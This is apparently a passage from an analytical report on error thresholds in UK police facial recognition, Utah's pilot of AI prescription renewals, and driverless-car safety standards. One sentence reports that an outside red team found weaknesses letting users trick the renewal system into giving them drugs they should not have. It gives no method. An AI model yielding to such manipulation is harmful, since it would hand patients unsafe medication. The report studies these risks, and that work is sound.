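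Real scores overlap in the same way. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes NPL's test of NeoFace, the software that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. In about 4,000 searches of a photograph collection, the highest score between two different people, excluding a pair of identical twins, was 0.653. In thirteen searches, the right person scored lower, typically because of reflections in glasses or shadows over the eyes. A threshold above 0.653 would have missed those thirteen correct matches, and any lower threshold would have allowed at least one wrong match.

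### The 2023 test of the Metropolitan Police's system

For the street test, 405 volunteers, mostly extras from acting agencies, mixed with the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. They walked past the cameras about 4,000 times. NPL later replayed the video against a watchlist, the set of photographs that the software compares faces with. This list held about 178,000 police custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. Police had never used a list more than about a twentieth as long, but a normal list would have produced too few false alerts to study. NPL also added the volunteers' photographs to measure how often the software found people who were on the list.

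The table gives results for one set of face-detection settings, with false alerts scaled to a watchlist of 10,000, about the size the Metropolitan Police used. The middle column shows the system's sensitivity.

| Match threshold | Wanted people found | False alerts per 100,000 passers-by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 65 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 27 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 14 |
| 0.62 | 82% | under 4 |
| 0.64 | 79% | under 4 |

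At a threshold of 0.56, 1.15% of the walks set off a false alert against the full list. A list of 10,000 has 17.8 times fewer faces to match by mistake, so the rate falls to about 0.065%, or 65 false alerts in a crowd of 100,000. At 0.60, the rate was 0.25% against the full list, which falls to 0.014% against the shorter one, or 14 false alerts in the same crowd. Raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.60 therefore prevents 51 false alerts, but the police miss 9 more of every 100 wanted people who walk past.

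A performance threshold is a requirement such as finding at least 80% of wanted people with at most 10 false alerts per 100,000 passers-by. These five settings are match thresholds, and only 0.62 would meet that requirement. The number of false alerts also depends on the length of the watchlist, so a police force that announces only its match threshold gives the public little information about the risk to passers-by. With a watchlist of only 1,000 photographs, a threshold of 0.56 would give about 7 false alerts per 100,000 people, half as many as a threshold of 0.60 gives with 10,000 photographs.

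The figures for the strictest settings are less certain than they look. No false alerts occurred at 0.64, and if all 4,000 walks were independent, the rule of three would put the rate below 4 per 100,000 with the shorter list. But each volunteer walked past about ten times, and some faces are much more prone to false matches. Both false alerts at 0.62 came from one person. If each volunteer counts as a single trial, the upper confidence bound at 0.64 rises to about 40 per 100,000.

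### Differences between ethnic groups

At a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 111 Black volunteers, 8 of the 98 Asian volunteers and 3 of the 170 White volunteers set off at least one false alert against the full list. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 0.60, only six volunteers set off a false alert, four Black and two Asian, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Mansfield called the system "equitable" at 0.60 and above and recommended that police use those settings where operationally possible.

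This conclusion depends on a lenient rule. NPL counted a system as equitable if the difference between groups was not statistically significant, and almost any system would meet that rule if the test were small enough. NPL's estimates for a typical London watchlist suggest that some difference remains at a threshold of 0.60. The estimated false-match rate is about 1 in 4,300 for Black men, 1 in 4,600 for Asian men and 1 in 4,700 for Black women, but below 1 in 10,000 for White men and women. A better reason to set a high threshold is that it makes false alerts rare for everyone.

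The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) said the test confirmed significant race and sex biases that police could reduce by changing their settings. The police's own summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, emphasised that some settings produce no statistically significant difference. Both descriptions fit the results, and the disagreement is over whether to trust the police to choose the setting.

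Differences in how often the software found people were smaller. At a threshold of 0.60, with slightly looser detection settings, it found 91% of Asian, 89% of White and 86% of Black volunteers, but these differences could be due to chance. Crowding had a clearer effect. On the busiest day the software found 77% of volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view.

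### Street cameras in use

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that the Metropolitan Police's cameras produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 at a threshold of 0.6. Ten were false, and the other 2,067 led to 962 arrests. POST gives the false-positive rate as 0.0003%, which implies that the cameras scanned roughly 3.3 million faces. That is 0.3 false alerts per 100,000 faces, far below the 14 expected from the NPL test. The mix of volunteers in the NPL test may explain some of the gap, since six people caused all its false alerts at 0.60 and Black and Asian people made more than half of the walks. The police watchlists may also have been shorter or had better photographs than the test's, and the police may have classed some wrong alerts as correct.

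The 0.0003% false alert rate is a share of everyone the cameras scanned. About one in 208 people who set off an alert was the wrong person. Neither figure covers wanted people the cameras missed, because nobody knows how many walked past.

Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, was one of the people the system misidentified. In February 2024, near London Bridge, it matched him to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), officers stopped and questioned Thompson, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Metropolitan Police to court.

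The claimants lost in April 2026. The court held that the Met's policy, adopted after Thompson's stop, set clear enough limits on where police may use the cameras and whom they may look for. South Wales Police had lost an earlier case, *Bridges*, because its rules on those points were too vague. The claimants did not argue that the cameras were disproportionate or that the Met had breached its equality duty, and the court said it was not judging the merits of the technology. It therefore found the policy lawful on the grounds raised, but did not decide how many false alerts are acceptable. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also thinks the narrow challenge left significant questions open. On the day of the ruling, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

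At least one police force has paused its street cameras without a court ordering it to. Essex Police did so after it identified possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

### Searches of stored photographs

Police also use face recognition after a crime. An officer uses a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera or a phone, to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. The software returns a list of the most similar faces. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, supplies this software, which is made by Cognitec. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an NPL test.

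A false alert in the street leads police to somebody who has just walked past the camera, whereas a false match in the database leads them to somebody whose photograph they kept after an arrest and who may never have been near the crime. That person doesn't know the search has taken place. But police have time to check a database match before they approach anybody, and they have little time to check an alert in the street.

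For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers reused the volunteers' photographs from 2022. They ran 3,513 searches for people who had a picture among the roughly 180,000 stored photographs and 3,914 for people who did not, so any match in the second set was false. The last three columns divide the false matches by the ethnicity of the person in the search picture.

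| Match threshold | Right person found | False match, all | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Black women had the highest false-match rate, 9.9% at a threshold of 0.80, compared with 0.1% for White women and 0.4% for Black men. News reports described the gap between Black and White women as hundredfold. At 0.70 the ratio was only about five, but the rates were 71.6% for Black women and 14.9% for White women, so a police force that tried to minimise the ratio would choose the worse setting. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software missed more people. It found 86.9% of Black volunteers, compared with 91.3% of White and 97.9% of Asian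 volunteers.

NPL also estimated who would be at the top of the list of false matches if the people in the search pictures had the same ethnic and sex profile as people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would be 27% of these top false matches, although they make up about 7% of the arrests in NPL's data. White men would be 29%, against 69% of arrests. The proportions in real searches will differ because the test collection, unlike the real database, had equal numbers from each group.

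The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test collection. The rule NPL used to scale false alerts down for a shorter watchlist can also scale them up, and it would raise the rate at a threshold of 0.85 from 0.2% of searches to about 20%. This is a rough estimate because the rule works best when errors are rare, but a threshold that looks strict in the test could still produce many false matches in use.

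### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, citing internal documents, reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025) that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across forces, then ordered a higher match threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

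In its documents, the council acknowledged that the change reduced the bias but said it had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". This reason is serious because a search may be the only way to identify a rapist or a missing child, and being listed as a possible match is not the same as being arrested. The Home Office told the journalists that trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it, and that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. The police were also under pressure to search more. In April 2025, their inspectorate had recommended that forces check images against the database before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

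The fall from 56% to 14% does not measure how many useful leads the police lost, because both figures include right and wrong matches. If the images police search with were as good as those in the NPL test, the software would keep, even at 0.90, at least 92% of the right matches it had found at a lower setting. At most 14 searches in 100 could have found the right person under the higher threshold, so at most about 15 would have done so before. The other 41 or more of the original 56 would have returned only wrong people, and losing them would have been a benefit.

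But police images are often much worse than that. A joint review in Scotland found that a sizeable portion of custody photographs were unusable for face recognition, and Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* attributes the low match rate there to poor images. A blurred picture also lowers the right person's score, so the higher threshold may have removed many real leads. The police could have checked this by searching for the known offender in a few hundred solved cases at both thresholds. The complaints showed that investigators wanted the longer lists back, which is weaker evidence of lost leads.

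The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is now in use, but the Home Office's summary contains a clue. It gives the operational setting an over 99% chance of finding the right person if that person is in the database. In the NPL test, the software reached that rate at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where at least 2.7% of the searches that should have found nobody produced a false match.

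Critics objected to both the threshold setting and the secrecy. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told the journalists that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. Charlie Whelton of the civil liberties group Liberty (2025) said it was deeply troubling that police kept using a system they knew was biased. The regulator, the ICO, had heard of the bias only a week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. The association of elected police commissioners, who oversee forces locally, said the absence of any known harm was "more by luck than design" (APCC, 2025).

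### Whether an officer's check makes a low threshold acceptable

The police defence depends on the human check. In evidence to the UK Parliament, face recognition researchers point out that people make the final identification by choosing from the software's list. Under the Home Office's rules, a trained user compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews the match, and the police look for other evidence before they act. If these checks caught every false match, the only drawback of a low threshold would be the extra time officers spent checking.

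The police can pursue the wrong person when a search returns only wrong people and officers accept one of them. In the NPL test, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 raised the share of searches that returned only wrong people from 0.2% to 2.7%. To keep the number of wrongly pursued people the same, officers would have to cut the share of those searches in which they accept someone by a factor of about 13. Some of this reduction would happen without any effort, because the extra faces have lower scores and may be easier to reject. But the software selects faces that resemble the suspect, so the ones that remain are hard for people to reject too. NPL left officers' checks out of its tests, so its results don't show how often officers accept a wrong person.

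Documented cases show that a is not zero. Police arrested Alvi Choudhury after a face recognition system flagged him as a possible suspect, and he learned of its role only after he complained. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that Thames Valley Police admitted the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but denied racial profiling on the grounds that officers had assessed the images themselves. That assessment was supposed to prevent a wrongful arrest but did not.

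By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches to the police chiefs' council. That is weak reassurance if people have to file a complaint to discover that software picked them out. The reports also leave out anyone the police questioned but did not arrest.

Police inspectors later found that some investigators were not following the rules. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) describes the inspectors' November 2026 report, based on the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and not evidence, and some did too little to confirm a match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results. The inspectors also found users searching with blurred pictures or pictures of several people. A low threshold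 is hardest to defend in these conditions, because it gives more wrong names to people who may not check them.

In the street, police do part of the checking after they have stopped someone, when the harm has already begun. Thompson eventually showed who he was, but Wilding and Boffey report that he says police held him for 30 minutes. A higher threshold might not have helped him, because brothers can look alike to both software and officers. The identical twins in NPL's test scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, well above any threshold in the street test. For close relatives, a quick and polite way to end the stop is a better safeguard than a higher threshold.

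### Who bears the errors and who chose the setting

A threshold that is too high harms victims of crime and the public because police fail to find an offender, while one that is too low harms innocent people who are wrongly matched. In the NPL tests, the people wrongly matched were disproportionately Black and Asian. In database searches, the people at risk of a wrong match are those whom police have photographed in custody. The inspectors found that forces had kept some custody images they should have deleted, so some people face this risk only because of a police mistake.

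The Metropolitan Police used the manufacturer's default threshold of 0.60 on the street, while the police chiefs' council chose the threshold for the national database. The council heard quickly from investigators who had lost leads, but people at risk of a false match could not object to a setting they did not know about. Because the police saw most of the benefit of a match and little of the loss from a wrong one, they were likely to overestimate the break-even error rate and accept too many errors. This doesn't prove that the lower threshold was wrong, but somebody without a stake in the number of leads should have reviewed the decision.

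In November 2026 the government announced plans for a law on police face recognition and an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). Police technologies would need independent testing for bias, and a legal code of practice would set standards for all forces. The Home Office also credits street cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in six months and reports a 10.5% fall in crime there from the previous year, though this comparison cannot show that the cameras caused the fall. The announcement does not specify a maximum rate for false matches or who will choose the match threshold.

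The Home Office expects the new search algorithm, which forces will be able to use from 2027, to reduce the conflict. In NPL's test, it found every person it should have found and made no false matches in any group over a wide range of thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. If it does as well in practice, the police can set a strict threshold without losing leads. But NeoFace also put the right person first in every photograph search in the 2023 test, which used mostly clear pictures of cooperative volunteers. A perfect score on such pictures is poor evidence of how an algorithm will perform on blurred security footage, where choosing a threshold is hardest.

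## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to approve an AI system for renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The company Doctronic built and operates the system. Utah's published agreement with Doctronic lists the drugs, the safeguards and the phases of the trial, with doctors checking fewer of the system's decisions in each phase. The agreement does not specify how well the system must perform to move from one phase to the next.

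Normally only a licensed clinician may authorise a renewal. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular state rules so that a company can test an AI product. Federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The agreement did not require a clinical trial like the one IDx ran before clinics could use its eye-screening system.

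### From request to renewal

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew 192 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed them. All the parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The system may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. The harm from a mistaken renewal depends heavily on the drug, because the list includes vitamin E and melatonin but also antidepressants, contraceptives and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding.

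A patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification service. They then photograph the bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks the name against the verified identity. If it can't match the name, it turns the patient away. Otherwise it looks the patient up in Surescripts, a database of prescriptions that pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a doctor.

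The patient then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it is causing side effects. Other questions cover allergies, recent illnesses, laboratory tests and everything else the patient takes. The system applies clinical guidelines to the answers and either sends the renewal to the patient's pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a doctor.

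Doctronic's main evidence before the launch was *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, by Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, who include the company's two founders. They compared the system with clinicians on 500 urgent-care video visits, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on whether a drug still suits a patient who has taken it for years. The study is therefore only level 2 evidence about renewals on the Trust Calibration Maturity Model.

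### Three phases without pass marks

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases by number of patients.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests approved, agreement with doctors, technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Also how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
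| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Also patient satisfaction and time taken |

The figures here follow the agreement, but press accounts differ on them. Some described the first phase as 250 renewals in each class of drug, or 2,250 across the nine classes. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, gives 250 patients in all, as the agreement does. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. If so, doctors would review about 100 patients' renewals instead of 1,000. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing. In May 2026 the Office proposed changes to the drug list and Doctronic's duties, but not to the size of the phases.

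The agreement calls the measures in the last column "benchmarks" but gives no figure for any of them. Doctronic must compare its system with "established clinical standards and physician decision-making patterns", but the text doesn't specify whether 95% agreement with doctors would pass or 85% would fail. It also sets no limit on catastrophic errors. Under a literal reading, the system enters the second phase when the 251st patient arrives, regardless of the results for the first 250.

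State officials don't read it that way. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in each phase before the next begins, and that they can cancel the pilot if it does not meet "safety benchmarks". The agreement does let the Office end the arrangement at any time for any reason. But without a figure, officials have to decide what counts as safe after they have seen the results, whereas IDx fixed its targets before its trial began.

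One defence is that nobody knew what rate of agreement to expect. If two doctors often disagree about renewals, a pass mark of 95% might fail a system as good as a doctor. That is a reason to wait for the first results before choosing a pass mark for agreement, but the Office could still have set a limit on dangerous mistakes at the start. It could also have used the first phase's results to set a pass mark for the second.

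### What 250 patients can establish

A phase of 250 patients is large enough to reveal common faults but could miss rare ones. If the software misread one label in 20, or regularly forgot to ask about allergies, doctors would almost certainly notice. If it made a serious error with one patient in 100, there would be an 8% chance that none appeared among the 250. By the rule of three, if 250 patients passed without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, the system would make about 12 serious errors among the 1,000 patients of the second phase, and doctors would discover them only after the pharmacy had the prescription. If the second phase also produced no serious errors, the upper bound for all 1,250 patients would fall to about 0.24%, or 240 errors per 100,000 patients.

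These bounds are averages over the whole list of drugs. If 10 of the first 250 patients took a blood thinner and all ten renewals were sound, the rate of serious errors with blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. A few hundred renewals of allergy tablets and vitamins would not lower that upper limit.

Counting patients also doesn't account for how long harm takes to appear. A drug may slowly become unsuitable as a patient's kidneys decline, and the damage may show only after several renewals. If demand were high, Doctronic could process 250 patients in a week, long before any of them finished a 90-day supply. Requiring a minimum number of months of follow-up would deal with this. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm of which it "becomes aware", but a patient with internal bleeding will go to a hospital, which may never contact Doctronic.

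About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. This is good news about the system and its doctors working together, but much weaker evidence about the system alone, because during the first phase a doctor can stop a dangerous renewal before it reaches the patient. The useful figure for deciding whether to move to the second phase is the number of serious errors the doctors had to stop. The Office came close to providing it. Doctronic used a published scale of medical risk to rate the cases in which its system and the doctors disagreed, and none of the reported cases was worse than "minor-to-moderate".

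The Office acknowledges that the early patients may also differ from later ones. Some later users may try to trick the system into giving them drugs they should not have, and an outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential weaknesses to such tricks. The Office judged that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard limits prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

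In the third phase, doctors would check only a sample of renewals. Suppose Doctronic handles 2,000 renewals a month and makes serious errors in two of them. Doctors who check a random 5% would find one error about every ten months, by which time Doctronic would have made about 20. Doctronic also plans to have an AI model review every conversation, which might find more errors, but that model may miss some of the same errors as the first. Doctors could instead check every blood thinner renewal and very few vitamin renewals, which would catch more of the dangerous errors for the same amount of work.

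### How often the doctors agreed

In May 2026 the Office released results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, that doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor reviewed those cases and usually found the extra information unnecessary. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate.

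The 97% figure comes from an easier test, because the second doctor saw only renewals that the first had questioned. A second opinion could therefore turn a disagreement into an agreement, but never the reverse. Suppose each doctor has an independent 30% chance of missing the problem with a dangerous renewal. The chance of approval rises from 30% with one doctor to 51% if approval from either of two is enough, and falls to 9% if both must approve.

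The percentages also allow a rough estimate of how many renewals would pass under the stricter rule, which requires both doctors to approve. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor approved 91 and the second approved 6 of the remaining 9, so 97 had at least one approval. If the second doctor was as strict as the first and would also have approved 91 of the full 100, then 85 of those were among the first doctor's 91. The approval rate under the stricter rule would therefore be about 85%.

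Utah officials have a reasonable answer to the 9% of disagreements. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, they report that doctors agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. This fits the estimate above, in which the two doctors would have agreed on 88 of the 100 renewals, slightly fewer than the 91 on which the first doctor agreed with the system. But if the second doctor was more lenient and would have approved all 91 renewals that the first doctor approved, the two would have agreed on 94. To find out which figure is right, Doctronic would have to send some of the approved renewals to a second doctor too.

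Even if the system agrees with doctors as often as they agree with each other, it may be less safe. Two doctors might disagree only about whether a blood test can wait another month, while the system might disagree just as rarely but sometimes miss a dangerous drug combination. The risk ratings are more useful here than the percentage because they separate harmless differences from harmful ones. The system and the doctors could also agree and both be wrong, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had collected. If it failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, a doctor could easily make the same mistake.

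Unlike the graders in the IDx-DR trial, the doctors worked for the company that made the system and knew what it had recommended. People who know a system's recommendation tend to agree with it, especially when most of the cases they check are fine. Doctronic could measure this effect by putting invented requests with a known danger in the doctors' queue and counting how many the doctors catch.

The sample was also small, as Fierce Healthcare notes. If it contained 250 cases, the AI would have recommended renewal in 180, including about five that neither doctor would have approved. The upper confidence bound on the rate of such failures would then be nearly 6%, twice the reported 3%.

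### The cost of caution

These agreement rates cover only the renewals that the system recommended. An operator can lower the error rate among automated decisions by escalating more of the difficult cases, but the system then saves less work.

Doctors judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious, or about 87 of the 280 cases the system escalated in 1,000 requests. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The Office, however, describes overcaution in a new system as "appropriate and welcome" in a data sheet quoted by TechTarget.

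Tuning is risky because the system can't identify which 87 escalations are unnecessary. The first row of the table uses the reported percentages, and the other two show invented settings. The less cautious setting stops escalating 43 of the unnecessary cases but also 19 that a doctor should have seen. The more cautious setting escalates the 100 renewals for which the system's confidence is lowest, including 12 of the questionable ones.

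| Setting, per 1,000 requests | Renewed automatically | Sent to a doctor | Questionable automatic renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 720 | 280 | 22 (3.0%) |
| Less cautious | 782 | 218 | 41 (5.2%) |
| More cautious | 620 | 380 | 10 (1.6%) |

Only a system that is better at telling safe cases from unsafe ones can reduce both wrong renewals and unnecessary escalations. For a given system, the best threshold for escalating a case to a doctor depends on the cost of a review and the harm a wrong renewal would do. If a review costs c and a wrong renewal does harm L, escalation is worthwhile when the chance of error is above c/L. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit. If a review costs the same, the threshold is about 8% when a wrong renewal does $500 of harm, and about 0.04% when it does $100,000 of harm, as it might with a blood thinner. A few hundred patients are too few to show that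 a system's chance of error is that low, so fixed rules about which drugs always need a doctor are more practical than relying on the system's own confidence.

The same formula shows why liability matters. Doctronic's terms of service denied responsibility for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. A company that counted only a $200 loss would escalate a case only when the chance of error was above about 20%. Doctronic has other reasons to be careful, including its reputation and the state's power to end the pilot, but $200 would not adequately compensate a patient who has a stroke. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot.

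### Missing records and the human baseline

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not their laboratory results, blood pressure or hospital notes. The pharmacy record may not show that a patient has kidney disease that makes a drug unsafe, or that a specialist has told them to stop taking it. The patient's own doctor may also not notice the renewal. Doctronic's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company adds its renewals to Surescripts but leaves it to patients to tell their doctors.

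In the May memorandum, the Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's full medical record or arrange a video appointment before renewing any prescription. It decided against this partly because people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, might lose access to the service. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or book a free appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

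The Office also argued that ordinary renewals are often made with no better information. Busy clinics work through queues of requests, sometimes without looking closely at recent tests. A Utah pharmacist can already give a patient an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. Comparing the system with ordinary practice is the right approach, but nobody has supplied the rate of serious errors in ordinary renewals, which the comparison requires. If that rate were 1%, 250 patients without a serious error would almost be enough to show that the system is no worse. If it were 0.01%, the system would need about 30,000. The Office concedes that the comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. Past test results also matter most in long-term treatment.

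The possible benefits are large. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed, and Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription. A system that renews a drug in minutes could prevent some of those deaths, in which case refusing to use it would also lead to deaths. But the estimate covers the whole country and every kind of missed treatment, and about three months into the pilot the Office had no robust evidence of benefits.

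Part of the Office's case against requiring full records doesn't hold up, namely its claim that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most. The same memorandum proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory results on file before it renews apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting. Patients on these drugs would also answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and would be referred to a doctor if any answer was worrying. They would see a doctor after about 90 days, and a doctor would then review their treatment twice a year. The Office proposed similar checks for steroids and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. The state's later slides record that one drug has been removed.

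### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that someone who keeps getting refills without this check may stay on an outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

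The state refused the next day, saying that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. This is a convincing reason not to stop the first phase if the doctors check carefully. It doesn't answer the board's worry about later phases, when patients will receive drugs before any doctor has looked at the case. The American College of Physicians (ACP) accepted that doctors were reviewing the current decisions but opposed letting the system approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time.

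The board only advises the state, so it could not stop the pilot. Zach Boyd, who directs the Office, later set up a joint working group with the board, and the state invited its members to examine the rates of agreement and escalation. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health policy professor at Stanford, warned in JAMA Health Forum about "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted system without the scrutiny the system faced at the start. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs once it has shown that the system is safe, but the 250 patients in the first phase would provide no direct evidence about those drugs.

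### The pilot by late 2026

Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in the first phase. The Office had begun an independent review of the results, so it no longer had to rely only on the company's doctors. The agreement ran for twelve months, until 24 October 2026. Doctronic needed an extension to continue under it after that date, and the agreement allows only one, of up to a year.

Meanwhile, the state expanded the programme. In early October it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide drugs and care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). It also announced outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health are among the organisations that will test AI tools and report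 back to the state (Utah News Dispatch, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*).

One of the new pilots lets a company called Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne creams and other treatments that patients apply to the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes its stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor must review them daily. Doctronic's agreement sets no such deadline. After that stage, doctors check a weekly sample of Nolla's prescriptions. The law professor Sara Gerke told the publication that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and questioned whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

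Nolla's twelve months begin when patients can use the service, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). This fixes a problem with the earlier Doctronic contract, whose twelve months began at signing, more than ten weeks before the launch. Nolla's first stage is even smaller than Doctronic's. If 100 patients went through it without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%. That rate is easier to accept for an acne cream, where most mistakes mean irritated skin, than for a list of drugs that includes blood thinners.

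## Driverless cars and crashes too rare to measure before launch

Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with no human driver in several American cities. It writes the driving software, owns the cars and decides when each version is ready to carry passengers, without needing a federal regulator's approval. Fatal crashes, the worst error, are so rare that a company can't observe enough of them before launch to compare its software with human drivers, so Waymo relies on other evidence. That evidence now shows that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. But crash averages did not indicate in 2025 that the same cars had begun driving past stopped school buses.

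### Three answers to "how safe is safe enough?"

The least demanding common standard is that a driverless car should be at least as safe as the average human driver. A German ethics commission took this view in 2017, when it said that licensing an automated system could be justified only if the system promised less harm than human driving. The German car industry has followed the principle since, according to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. Koopman and Widen also discuss Kalra and Groves, who in 2017 popularised the idea that cars should be on the road even if they are only 10% safer than people. The average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A car could meet it and still drive worse than most sober people, and the standard doesn't account for who gets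 hurt.

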